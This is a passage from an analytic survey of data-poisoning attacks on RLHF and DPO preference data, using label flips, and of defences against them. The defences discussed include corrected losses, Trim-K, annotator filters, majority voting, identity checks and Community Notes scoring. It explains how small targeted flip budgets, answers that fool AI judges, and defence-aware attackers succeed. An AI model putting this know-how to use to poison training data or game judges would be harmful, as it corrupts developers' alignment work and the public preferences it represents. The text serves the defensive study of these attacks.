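The obvious remedy is to train the model on texts that it misjudges, labelled with the correct verdict. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 answers, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces a solution without giving one, and labelled these fragments as wrong. Two judges trained on these fragments and the 160,000 existing examples almost never accepted any of the ten empty answers on the first benchmark, although none of the ten was in the new data. The smaller judge also agreed closely with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

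The protection was weaker on the second set of questions, where the larger new judge still accepted some empty answers about 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that they covered only phrases that open an answer, and that phrases at the end, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also fool a judge.

Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea of adversarial training for reward models to a 2016 proposal to search for texts on which reward models and annotators disagree. They consider that approach expensive because it relies on people. Adv-RM avoids the expense by using disagreement between two reward models in place of human judgment. It keeps a crafted answer if the target model scores it above average and the two models disagree about it far more than they do about ordinary answers. It then pairs the crafted answer with an above-average answer from an ordinary model and labels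 the crafted one as worse. The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that model too. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The main benefit was that policies trained on the improved reward models kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model before their quality declined. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, and the reward model's score on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. Using many more than 1,000 crafted pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The procedure took 672 hours of processor time, three times as much as ordinary RLHF.

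People checked the attacks but not these improvements. Bukharin and colleagues measured the policies' quality with AI judges and with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, one of the reward models that their own attack had fooled. The policies may well be better, but some of the measured gain could come from errors that the graders share. The attack's failure after two rounds is also limited evidence of safety, because a different method of attack might still succeed.

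Adv-RM also cannot find an error that both reward models make. If a city trained two models on the same comparisons, both might give weight to a stated cost, and the invented figure would not make them disagree. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model itself to guide the search for such failures. It includes a template for prompting a language model to improve one named quality of a lower-scoring answer and change nothing else, which could help separate features that usually occur together.

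The opposite mistake may matter more for societal preferences. Two reward models can also disagree because they learned from different people. If one had learned from a district that wants a skate park and the other from a district that doesn't, a good plan for a skate park could look like a crafted text, and Adv-RM would record it as the worse answer without human review. In the tests on the two Nemotron models, there were such doubts about roughly a fifth of the crafted answers, which annotators did not judge worse than the answers those texts had beaten. Having people check each pair before it enters the training data would catch many such mistakes but bring back the expense Adv-RM was designed to avoid.

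## Training methods that tolerate corrupted preferences

If contributors make mistakes at random, a developer who knows how often they do so can recover the true result. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer plan A, and each recorded answer has a 10% chance of flipping. On average, the record then shows 58 to 42. More generally, if a share p of residents prefer A and ε is the flip rate, the recorded share p′ is

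$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p=\frac{p'-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With p′ at 0.58 and ε at 0.1, the second formula gives 0.6, the honest result.

Now suppose an attacker flips ten votes for A. The flip rate is again 10%, but the recorded split is 50 to 50, and the correction leaves it unchanged. If the attacker flips 30 votes for A, the recorded split is 30 to 70. With ε at 0.3, the formula then estimates that nobody prefers A, although 60% of residents do. Random flips pull every result towards 50 to 50, so the correction pushes results away from 50 to 50, which enlarges any false majority an attacker has created.

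Even when errors are random, the correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies chance variation in the sample. The variation grows by a factor of 1.25 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 30% and 10 at 45%. Since chance variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a city with a flip rate of 45% would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to be as sure of the result as it would be with no flips.

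### Building the correction into DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same idea to the loss. Let z be the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss, so that an ordinary record costs ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) and the reversed record costs ℓ(−z). The goal is a new loss, $\tilde\ell$, whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean data. For a record and its reversal, that requires

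$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-z)=\ell(z),\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-z)+\varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(z)=\ell(-z)$$

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

$$\tilde\ell(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare such losses by the weight each gives a record in the gradient. Ordinary DPO uses 1 − p, where p is now the policy's implied probability of the recorded answer. The corrected loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every record, which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.75 at 30%. Since every record gets the same increase, the side with more records gains more total weight. This restores an honest majority that random flips have reduced, but it also strengthens a majority that an attacker has created.

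An older variant, usually called label smoothing, subtracts ε from the weight instead. In the example with 30 targeted flips, it would give A a 42% share, compared with 30% for ordinary DPO and zero for the corrected loss. Label smoothing moves the result further towards 50–50, which makes it the wrong correction for random errors but limits the damage from a false majority.

Both losses also need a value for ε. A developer could estimate it by asking the same people the same question twice. Someone whose answers flip independently 10% of the time would contradict themselves on 18% of the repeated questions. But an attacker who gives the same false answer both times would look reliable, so the estimate would miss the errors that do the most harm.

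### Flip rates that depend on the comparison

Careless mistakes are not equally likely everywhere. Long or confusing answers are harder to compare, and Xu and colleagues consider a single flip rate for a whole data set unrealistic. They cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flips can reduce a model's win rate, which measures how often its answers beat a competitor's, by 30%. Their method estimates a separate flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each comparison and uses the loss

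$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log\big((1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i+\varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big)\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the policy's implied probability of the recorded answer. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the two answers, how probable the language model finds them, and the scores that the policy implies for them. Xu and colleagues first train the language model for a while as a warm-up. They then alternate between updating the flip model and the language model.

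The gradient weight of each comparison becomes

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_i}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_i+\varepsilon_i}\,(1-p_i)$$

If the policy gives the recorded answer a probability of only 5%, an $\varepsilon_i$ of 0.1 lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.27. When $\varepsilon_i$ is 0.5, the weight is zero because the record gives no information about what people prefer. Above 0.5, the weight is negative, and training treats the record as evidence for the opposite answer.

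Xu and colleagues name malicious alteration as one cause of flipped labels, and they claim that their method learns the right policy if it estimates the flip rates accurately. A targeted attack makes accurate estimates unlikely. The method estimates flip rates from features that don't depend on which answer won, so it assigns the same rate to all 100 votes on the two plans for the square. For that pair, the best fit is again $(p'-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, provided the result lies between 0 and 1, so ten targeted flips would still produce a tie.

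The method also cannot infer the flip rate from the votes on one pair, since a recorded split of 58 to 42 is equally consistent with a true split of 60 to 40 and 10% errors, or with a true split of 58 to 42 and no errors. It has to learn from how errors vary across many comparisons. It might therefore help against an attacker who only flips comparisons between very long answers, but an attacker who picks comparisons by their resemblance to a target text has no reason to leave such a pattern. Also, if the policy learns the attacker's preference during the warm-up, the honest records will contradict it and lose weight.

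### A few outliers, or any share of the data

Another approach drops the flip rate and assumes that most records are sound and a few are badly wrong. Bukharin and another group of colleagues proposed such a method in 2024, before the adversarial training of reward models described earlier. It fits the scores and the corruption together by giving every comparison its own offset $\delta_i$:

$$\min_{r,\;\delta\ge 0}\;\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})+\delta_i\big)+\lambda\,\delta_i\Big]$$

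A positive offset can account for a record that the scores make unlikely, but it incurs a penalty of λ per unit. The best offset is zero for a record that fits the scores reasonably well. For one that fits badly, the offset grows until the record's weight in the gradient falls to λ, which caps each record's influence. With λ at 0.3, a record that the model considers 5% likely has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.95.

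This method works well against isolated false records on questions where many honest contributors agree. Its guarantee requires the number of false records to grow more slowly than the data set, so it covers an attacker with a fixed number of false answers better than one who always controls 1% of the data. The method can't help when an attacker has flipped every record that would contradict the false ones, because the flipped records then don't look like outliers.

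Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume the least about the attacker, who may change up to a share ε of the data in any way. They identify the reward models that remain plausible despite the corruption, then choose a policy that does well even under an unfavourable one. Their assumption covers deliberate attacks as well as random noise, although *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists the work among defences against random noise.

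No guarantee of this kind can eliminate the error. Suppose 100 recorded votes are split 50 to 50, and an attacker may have flipped up to ten of them. The honest result could be anything from 40 to 60 up to 60 to 40, and the votes can't be used to narrow that range. With a million votes and up to 100,000 flipped, the range would be the same in percentage terms. Collecting more data averages out random errors but not the uncertainty from arbitrary corruption, which grows at least in proportion to the share of votes the attacker controls.

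By the same arithmetic, if the record shows plan A ahead 70 to 30 and the attacker flipped at most ten votes, plan A won the original vote by at least 60 to 40. Yang and colleagues' minimum number of flips provides a similar assurance for log-linear policies, because an attacker cannot reach a target that requires more flips than they can make.

### Four filters against targeted flips

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can try to clean the data or blur it. Wu and colleagues tested four defences of this kind, which other researchers had developed for ordinary classification, against their own label flips:

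- Spectral removal represents each comparison as a list of numbers, with the winning text first, and deletes records that lie unusually far out along the directions in which the data vary most.
- High-loss removal trains a reward model, deletes the comparisons it fits worst, and trains again. Wu and colleagues deleted 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, a number that a real developer would not know.
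- Meta-Sift uses repeated training to separate data that are probably clean from the rest.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels, a technique from differential privacy, and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate what the labels were.

On the safety data, where the attack had succeeded completely by flipping 0.3% of the labels, none of the three defences tested made a significant difference. The researchers left out Meta-Sift there because training a language model repeatedly was impractical. They ran the attack and the defence test only once each.

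| Data | Spectral removal | High-loss removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Hopper and Walker2D, simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Considerably better |
| Reacher, simulated robot | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | No such advantage |
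| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Usually close to ALIBI | Best, but limited |
| Amazon reviews, 10% flipped | Not very effective | Not very effective | Attack success down from 100% to about 60% (promotion) and 40% (demotion) |

ALIBI gave the clearest improvement on the Amazon reviews, but the demoted review still ranked much lower than it should have, and the promoted one still ranked above most of the others. On the simulated robots, attacks remained fairly successful against every defence once 10% of the labels were false.

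### Why the filters miss the flips

High-loss removal assumes that the records a model predicts worst are the false ones. In the earlier example, where 11 flips left plan B ahead by 51 to 49, a fitted model gives A a probability of 49%, so each vote for A has a loss of 0.71 and each vote for B has a loss of 0.67. If the filter deletes the 16 records with the highest loss, it deletes 16 honest votes for A, and B's lead grows from two votes to 18.

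The filter does better when false records are a minority of the records on a question. In the safety data, however, an attacker can pick an answer and reverse nearly all the comparisons it loses. A reward model fits these false labels easily because they are consistent. Researchers often rely on networks learning general patterns before they memorise errors, but coordinated flips also form a pattern, so a network can learn them early.

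Spectral removal targets unusual content, but a label flip leaves both texts unchanged and only swaps their order in the representation. Ninety such swaps among 30,000 comparisons probably have little effect on the directions in which the data vary most.

Differential privacy limits the effect of a single label, but the limit weakens when an attacker coordinates many labels. If one label can change the odds of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.1, the guarantee allows 90 coordinated labels to change them by a factor of up to about 5,000, though an actual attack may achieve less. ALIBI still weakened the attack on the Amazon data, where the attacker flipped 450 labels.

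Manual checking cannot reliably replace training methods that tolerate corrupted preferences. Wu and colleagues point out that preferences have no correct answer to compare them with, so a checker can mistake a false label for an unusual opinion.

### Removing the comparisons that could do the most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published in October 2026, presents a method that removes the comparisons whose labels would matter most if they were false. Unlike these filters, it doesn't try to identify the false labels. The researchers describe it as the first version of DPO designed to withstand strategically chosen flips.

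The method builds on the fact that, for a log-linear policy, flipping a comparison shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed vector. The length of that vector is the comparison's impact score:

$$s_i=\beta\,\|\psi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\psi(x_i,y_{l,i})\|$$

Swapping the winner and loser changes the vector's direction but not its length, so the developer can calculate the score correctly even if the attacker has already flipped the label. The developer chooses a number K that is at least as large as the attack budget. The basic method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest scores before training and minimises the average DPO loss over the remaining set G:

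$$\tilde F_G(\theta)=\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i\in G}\tilde\ell_i(\theta)$$

where N is the number of comparisons and $\tilde\ell_i$ now stands for the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded label, true or false.

A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all the data but reduces the weight of the top K comparisons, giving the one ranked r a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the highest-ranked comparison had a weight of 0.09 and those near the cut-off had weights close to 1.

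Both versions can also include a penalty for moving away from the reference policy's weights. The penalty makes it harder for corrupted preferences to shift the policy, but it also limits what the policy learns from honest data.

### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee compares the gradient under Trim-K, trained on the attacked data, with the gradient that ordinary DPO would have on clean data. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the j-th highest score and δ(K) the highest score that remains after trimming. For any set of at most K flips, the two gradients differ by no more than

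$$\bar\Delta=\underbrace{\frac{K\,\delta(K)+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{cost of removing data}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,\delta(K)}{N-K}}_{\text{flips that survive}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 1, the rest have a score of 0.1, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. Against ordinary DPO, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 0.1. After Trim-K removes the 100 high-scoring comparisons, the maximum shift falls to 0.011. But the formula's first term, which accounts for the removed data, can be as large as 0.11, so the formula allows a total of about 0.12, more than the attacker could achieve with no defence.

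The limit on the gradient error, when calculated from the scores alone, is never lower for Trim-K than for ordinary DPO. The same reasoning applied to ordinary DPO gives a limit of $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, and the formula for Trim-K already contains that sum. Trimming helps when the removed comparisons would have taught the policy much the same as the rest, because the error it actually introduces is then far below the limit. A developer would need clean labels to measure that error. The researchers say that the guarantee does not rank one defence above another.

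The limit on the gradient also limits how much the flips can change the policy. At every step, the weights stay within $\bar\Delta/\mu$ of those from clean training, where μ measures how sharply the training loss curves. For any prompt, the divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that distance. These results require a log-linear policy, training that stays within a bounded region around the reference weights, and a K that covers every flip. They do not apply to comparisons that an attacker adds.

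Trim-K is awkward for public consultations because it scores each comparison only by how different the two options are. When many residents vote on the same pair, all their votes get the same score, so Trim-K can't single out the suspicious ones. It also removes votes on the most dissimilar options first, such as a garden and a car park, though these may be the choices the city most needs to get right.

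### Tests with nearly a third of the labels flipped

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a log-linear policy on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 48,000 of the labels (30%). They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. They chose which labels to flip at random, by highest impact score, or with Yang and colleagues' greedy attack, which is meant to push the policy in the opposite direction from clean training.

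The table shows how far each trained policy is from the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, measured by average KL divergence over lists of 100 candidate replies. Zero means the two policies are identical. The divergence does not measure how good the replies are.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
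| Ordinary DPO with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Chowdhury's corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Chowdhury's loss did best against random flips, with a quarter of ordinary DPO's divergence, but worst against targeted flips, with nearly four times ordinary DPO's divergence. The researchers had given it the true flip rate in every test, so the failure comes from its assumption that flips are random. A defence that does very well in tests with random errors may therefore be worse than no defence when an attacker chooses the errors.

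Trim-K did best against the highest-impact flips, but in that test the attacker had flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flips and discarded almost 28,000 unflipped comparisons. This lowered the share of false labels from 30% to about 25%, but the resulting policy was further from the clean one than the policy ordinary DPO produced.

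Adding the penalty lowered the divergence to 0.118. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since ordinary DPO with the same penalty reached 0.130, and trimming contributed the remaining 9%. Which comparisons were trimmed mattered, because removing the same number at random gave a worse result in all ten trials.

WDPO, a method designed for preferences that shift between groups or over time, did best against the targeted attack. Its divergence was about 0.1 in every test, including with no attack. It penalises distance from the reference weights, and a policy that hardly responds to its data gives both attackers and honest contributors less influence.

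The data also made the stress test harsher than its nominal 30% flip rate. In 35,256 of the comparisons, both replies had identical features, possibly because the text model read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and reply together. The policy learns nothing from these comparisons, so an attacker who avoids them can flip 38% of the rest.

### The cost on clean data

Trim-K adds no divergence in the "no attack" column because the researchers set K to zero, which switched it off. A developer who feared an attack would not do that. When they kept K at 48,000 on clean data, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K, both smaller than the damage from 30% random flips. The penalty produced a larger divergence of 0.069.

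A second set of experiments, with 6,000 comparisons from each of three data sets, shows when the trade-off is worthwhile. Their measure covers only the two recorded answers to each prompt, so the values are not comparable with those above.

| Data | Method | 5% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | Ordinary DPO | 0.015 | 0.110 |
| | Trim-K with the penalty | 0.030 | 0.039 |
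| HH-RLHF | Ordinary DPO | 0.015 | 0.120 |
| | Trim-K with the penalty | 0.039 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | Ordinary DPO | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| | Trim-K with the penalty | 0.024 | 0.030 |

The defence clearly helped when 30% of the data was corrupted, but at 5% it moved the policy further from the clean one than the attack did. Most of the poisoning attacks described earlier needed 5% of the data or less, so on this evidence a developer might do better without the defence.

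That conclusion depends on the attacker's goal. In these tests, the attacker tried to reverse the whole policy, and flipping 5% of the labels was far too little to do that. An attacker who promotes a single answer needs fewer flips and barely changes the average divergence over thousands of prompts. The experiments do not show whether Trim-K would stop that attack, and their measure could fail to detect it if it succeeded.

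K is also hard to choose. With 20% of labels flipped, the researchers picked the K that brought the policy closest, on held-out data, to one trained on clean labels. That K was large enough for the guarantee to apply in only 15 of 36 cases, and for Trim-K without the penalty it was almost always zero. A developer worried about poisoning does not have a policy trained on clean labels, so they could not choose K this way.

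The results on neural networks are preliminary. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels and trained a network with eight hidden units on fixed text features. The average divergence over three runs was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with both trimming and the penalty. Recalculating the impact scores during training reduced the last figure to 0.106. Trimming alone again gave worse results. The guarantee does not cover such networks.

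### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a developer trains a model can exploit the method. Suppose the attacker wants the model to learn that only 30% of residents prefer plan A, when 60% actually do. With ordinary training, the attacker must flip 30 of every 100 votes. If the developer uses Chowdhury's correction with ε set to 0.3, the attacker needs to flip only 18, or 40% fewer, because the correction turns a recorded share of 42% into (0.42 − 0.3)/0.4, or 30%.

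The experiments with Trim-K and its rivals did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence, because the researchers fixed each set of flips before applying any defence. They note that their guarantee covers every possible set of up to K flips, including those chosen by someone who knows the method, but this guarantee never improves on ordinary DPO when calculated from scores alone. Wu and colleagues likewise tested their defences against the attacks that had worked best on undefended models, without adapting the flips to each defence. A stronger test would let the attacker optimise again after the developer has chosen a defence, as Min and colleagues did in part for vote rigging.

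An attacker who knows the text features could work out which comparisons Trim-K will remove and flip some of the rest. How much this restriction weakens the attack depends on the scores. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, it reduces the largest possible shift from 0.1 to 0.011. If all the comparisons have similar scores, it barely reduces the shift.

Trim-K also needs the complete data set before training starts, so it does not fit online RLHF, in which developers collect answers while the policy is still learning. To use Trim-K online, a developer would have to recalculate the ranking as answers arrive, and an attacker could watch how the policy responds and change tactics between rounds. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes both an attack and a defence for this setting.

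## Limiting each contributor's influence and telling attack from disagreement

Only 70 annotators labelled the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the open safety data set that Wu and colleagues used for their attack on a language model. They point out that four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. If the work were divided equally, each annotator would label about 1.4% of the pairs, more than four times the 0.3% of labels that was enough to promote or demote an answer in their experiment. A single dishonest annotator might therefore be able to carry out the attack if assigned the right comparisons.

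Wu and colleagues recommend collecting data from many people, each labelling a small part. If 10,000 people each labelled 33 pairs, an attacker would need about 30 of them to control 0.3% of the labels. They also recommend giving each question to many people and recording the majority answer.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose 6% of contributors are malicious and the developer assigns five contributors to each question at random. If all honest contributors agree on a question, the attackers win it only when they hold at least three of the five places:

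$$P=\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.06^{\,j}\,0.94^{\,5-j}\approx 0.2\%$$

With a single answer per question, they would win 6% of these questions, so the majority vote cuts their success by a factor of thirty.

When honest people split 60 to 40 on a contested question, however, the minority option wins about 32% of five-person votes without any attack. If the attackers back that option, the chance that any one answer favours it rises from 40% to 43.6%, and it wins about 38% of those votes.

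| Answers per question | Attackers win where honest people agree | Minority option wins at 60 to 40, no attack | Minority option wins at 60 to 40, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% | 43.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 32% | 38% |
| 101 | Almost never | 2% | 10% |

On contested questions, the attack adds 3.6 percentage points with one answer per question and about six with five. Redundancy therefore protects least on the questions where a society most needs a record of its preferences. A very large number of answers per question does help, because attackers with 6% of the votes can then reverse only questions on which honest people are split more closely than about 53 to 47. But fewer questions can then be covered, since 330,000 answers are enough for 66,000 questions at five answers each and fewer than 3,300 at 101 each.

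Recording only the winner also discards how close the vote was. Taking the majority vote of five people turns an honest split of 60 to 40 into 68 to 32, which nearly doubles the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores, from 0.41 to 0.77. Coyne argues that when annotators provide evidence about a community's standards, the percentage is more appropriate than a yes or no, because the developer wants to estimate the spread of opinion. A developer could follow the advice to collect several answers and keep all of them.

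These figures also depend on assigning questions to contributors at random. If contributors choose their own questions, three attackers can pick the same one and win every five-person vote on it.

### Filters that remove honest people

Limiting each person to a few comparisons makes dishonest contributors harder to recognise. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests checking whether a person's choices agree with the ratings derived from everyone's comparisons. It notes that the check is more reliable when each person makes more comparisons, but that this makes the group of raters less diverse.

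Filtering out random clickers can be much more accurate when each person gives more answers. Suppose attentive people agree with the overall ranking 73% of the time and random clickers 50% of the time. With ten answers each, a filter that requires seven agreements lets through 17% of the random clickers and rejects 27% of the attentive people. With 100 answers each and a requirement of 62, both error rates are about 1% or less.

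Even a reliable check of this kind measures agreement, and people may disagree sincerely. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three common filters distinguish spammers from people with unusual views. One estimates how likely each annotator is to give the true answer, and the other two score annotators by their agreement with others. The test needed data that still included known spammers, and only two of the 22 data sets considered were suitable. One had 123 people judging whether chatbot conversations were safe, 19 of them spammers. The other had 207 crowdworkers answering questions about their experience of the work, 40 of them spammers.

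On the crowdworker survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody did. Removing someone improves accuracy only if that person is a spammer, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off must have been genuine. On the chatbot data, two filters did better than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%. Beyond that, every filter moved the average answer away from the genuine annotators' average.

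The filters failed partly because they assume that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with many other people, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove an honest dissenter. These spammers were not trying to change a result, and an attacker who answers honestly except on one topic would probably be even harder to find.

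*NUTMEG* (2025) proposes keeping dissenters by looking for disagreement that is systematic within a group. In simulations, the method recovered the answers of both a majority and a minority, although the minority supplied only a quarter as much data. As spam rose from 0 to 25%, accuracy for the minority fell by 4.22% on average. The method has trouble with questions that too few members of the minority have answered. It also seems vulnerable to coordinated attackers, because they too disagree systematically and could claim to belong to any group they want to speak for.

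### Filtering people who contradict themselves

Another kind of filter checks whether each person's answers are consistent. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many recorded answers don't express a stable preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although they differed only in wording.

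This inconsistency did not cancel out. In a data set on harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points, although the abstract gives 13 points as the effect of filtering. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

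It isn't clear which set of verdicts is closer to what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the inconsistent annotators' more lenient ratings as less stable judgements and argue that inattention alone does not explain them. But part of the pattern could come from the scale. The threshold for inconsistency is a 15-point gap between ratings of two similar prompts, and someone who rates almost every prompt above 90 cannot produce a gap that large, so strict annotators may look consistent for that reason alone. Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the result does not show that the filter removes a particular social group. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

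A consistency filter could make a system less secure, because an attacker who lies consistently passes it. If 6% of contributors are attackers and the filter removes half of the honest contributors but none of the attackers, the attackers' share rises to 11%.

### Unvetted users as annotators

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from ordinary users, whom they can't easily test. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If people on average prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

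$$\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)$$

A user with an η of 1 chooses as carefully as an ideal annotator, and one with an η of 0 chooses at random. If μ is 0.74, the first should choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and the second in about 25. The developer estimates η for each user and discards the data of those with low estimates.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users. In the main experiments, keeping the most attentive 80% raised a DPO-trained model's win rate against its starting version by one to six percentage points. The filter had no effect on the win rate when the same model produced both answers, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

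In these simulations, a reward model made every attentive choice, so the users had no real differences of opinion. With real people, the method could mistake those with minority preferences for careless users. Suppose someone likes the weaker model's plain style and chooses the stronger model in only 13 of 50 comparisons. A random clicker would do this less than once in a thousand times, so the choices are strong evidence of a real preference. But the formula has no value of η for a person who consistently disagrees with the average. The closest value is 0, which represents random clicking.

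An attacker is much less likely to be caught, because someone who lies in two of 50 comparisons and answers the rest attentively still chooses the stronger model about 35 times. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when the stronger model's win rate varies between them. That could protect a minority with different tastes, though it might also give coordinated attackers their own group.

A developer could test whether people are paying attention without testing their opinions, for example by asking which of two plans includes a car park before asking which one they prefer. Test questions about values are less suitable if the developer decides the correct answers, because using them in a public consultation would exclude people for disagreeing with the city.

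### One account per person

Small shares and majority votes work only if different accounts belong to different people. A city can require an identity document and compare it with a list of residents, as it would for an election. A less demanding option is proof of personhood, a credential showing that the holder is a real person who has not already registered, ideally without revealing who they are. An issuer can check government documents, use a body scan, or have everyone register in person at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once.

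Such a check makes fake accounts more expensive. The 21 extra votes that plan B needed were almost free when an email address was enough. With one credential per person, the attacker must recruit, pay or deceive 21 people. This may still be affordable, since the votes would cost €420 if people lent their credentials for €20 each. The credential also cannot prove that its holder answers honestly or without a chatbot. The studies of poisoned preferences and rigged votes described above did not test proof of personhood, so the case for it here rests on reasoning about cost.

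Identity checks can also change the result by keeping honest people out. A World Bank estimate published in 2022 found that about 850 million people had no official identification. Body scans don't require identification, but they exclude people who can't reach a scanner or don't trust the company that runs it. World, a project that scans people's irises, has had to suspend operations in Kenya and Spain after the authorities objected.

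Suppose 520 residents want to keep a bus route and 480 want to close it. If the city's identity check requires a document that 15% of the supporters and 2% of the opponents lack, the recorded vote is 442 to 470 and the route closes. No one has cheated, but the result is the same as if the opponents had added more than 40 fake accounts. Baum lists US voter identification rules among the design decisions that people don't always make without bias. A city that chose its identity check because it expected this result would be manipulating the vote in his sense.

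### Counting agreement between opponents

A system can also limit the power of any one faction by rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, on the social network X, is the best-studied example. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta uses a similar algorithm.

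Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the method, which predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. μ is the average rating, and $i_u$ reflects how generous the user is. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. $i_n$ is the remaining support for the note, which viewpoint doesn't explain. The algorithm fits all these values to the ratings while penalising large ones. X publishes the note if $i_n$ exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

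A simplified version shows why a one-sided majority fails to get a note shown. Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all users are equally generous, every user is at +1 or −1, and each rating adds a penalty of 0.15 times $i_n^2$ plus 0.03 times $f_n^2$. If 50 users at +1 all call a note helpful, its $i_n$ is only 0.08, because the algorithm attributes most of the support to their shared viewpoint. Another 11 helpful ratings from the same side leave it there, but 11 from users at −1 raise $i_n$ to just over 0.40, and the note appears.

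A user's position depends only on how they rated other notes, so an attacker can give accounts different rating histories and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 such accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes, and the accounts spread across most of the range that real users occupy. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, they estimated that up to 10.7% would need fewer than ten more ratings to pass the threshold. An identity check would make these ratings harder to obtain, but an attacker might well find ten real people willing to give them.

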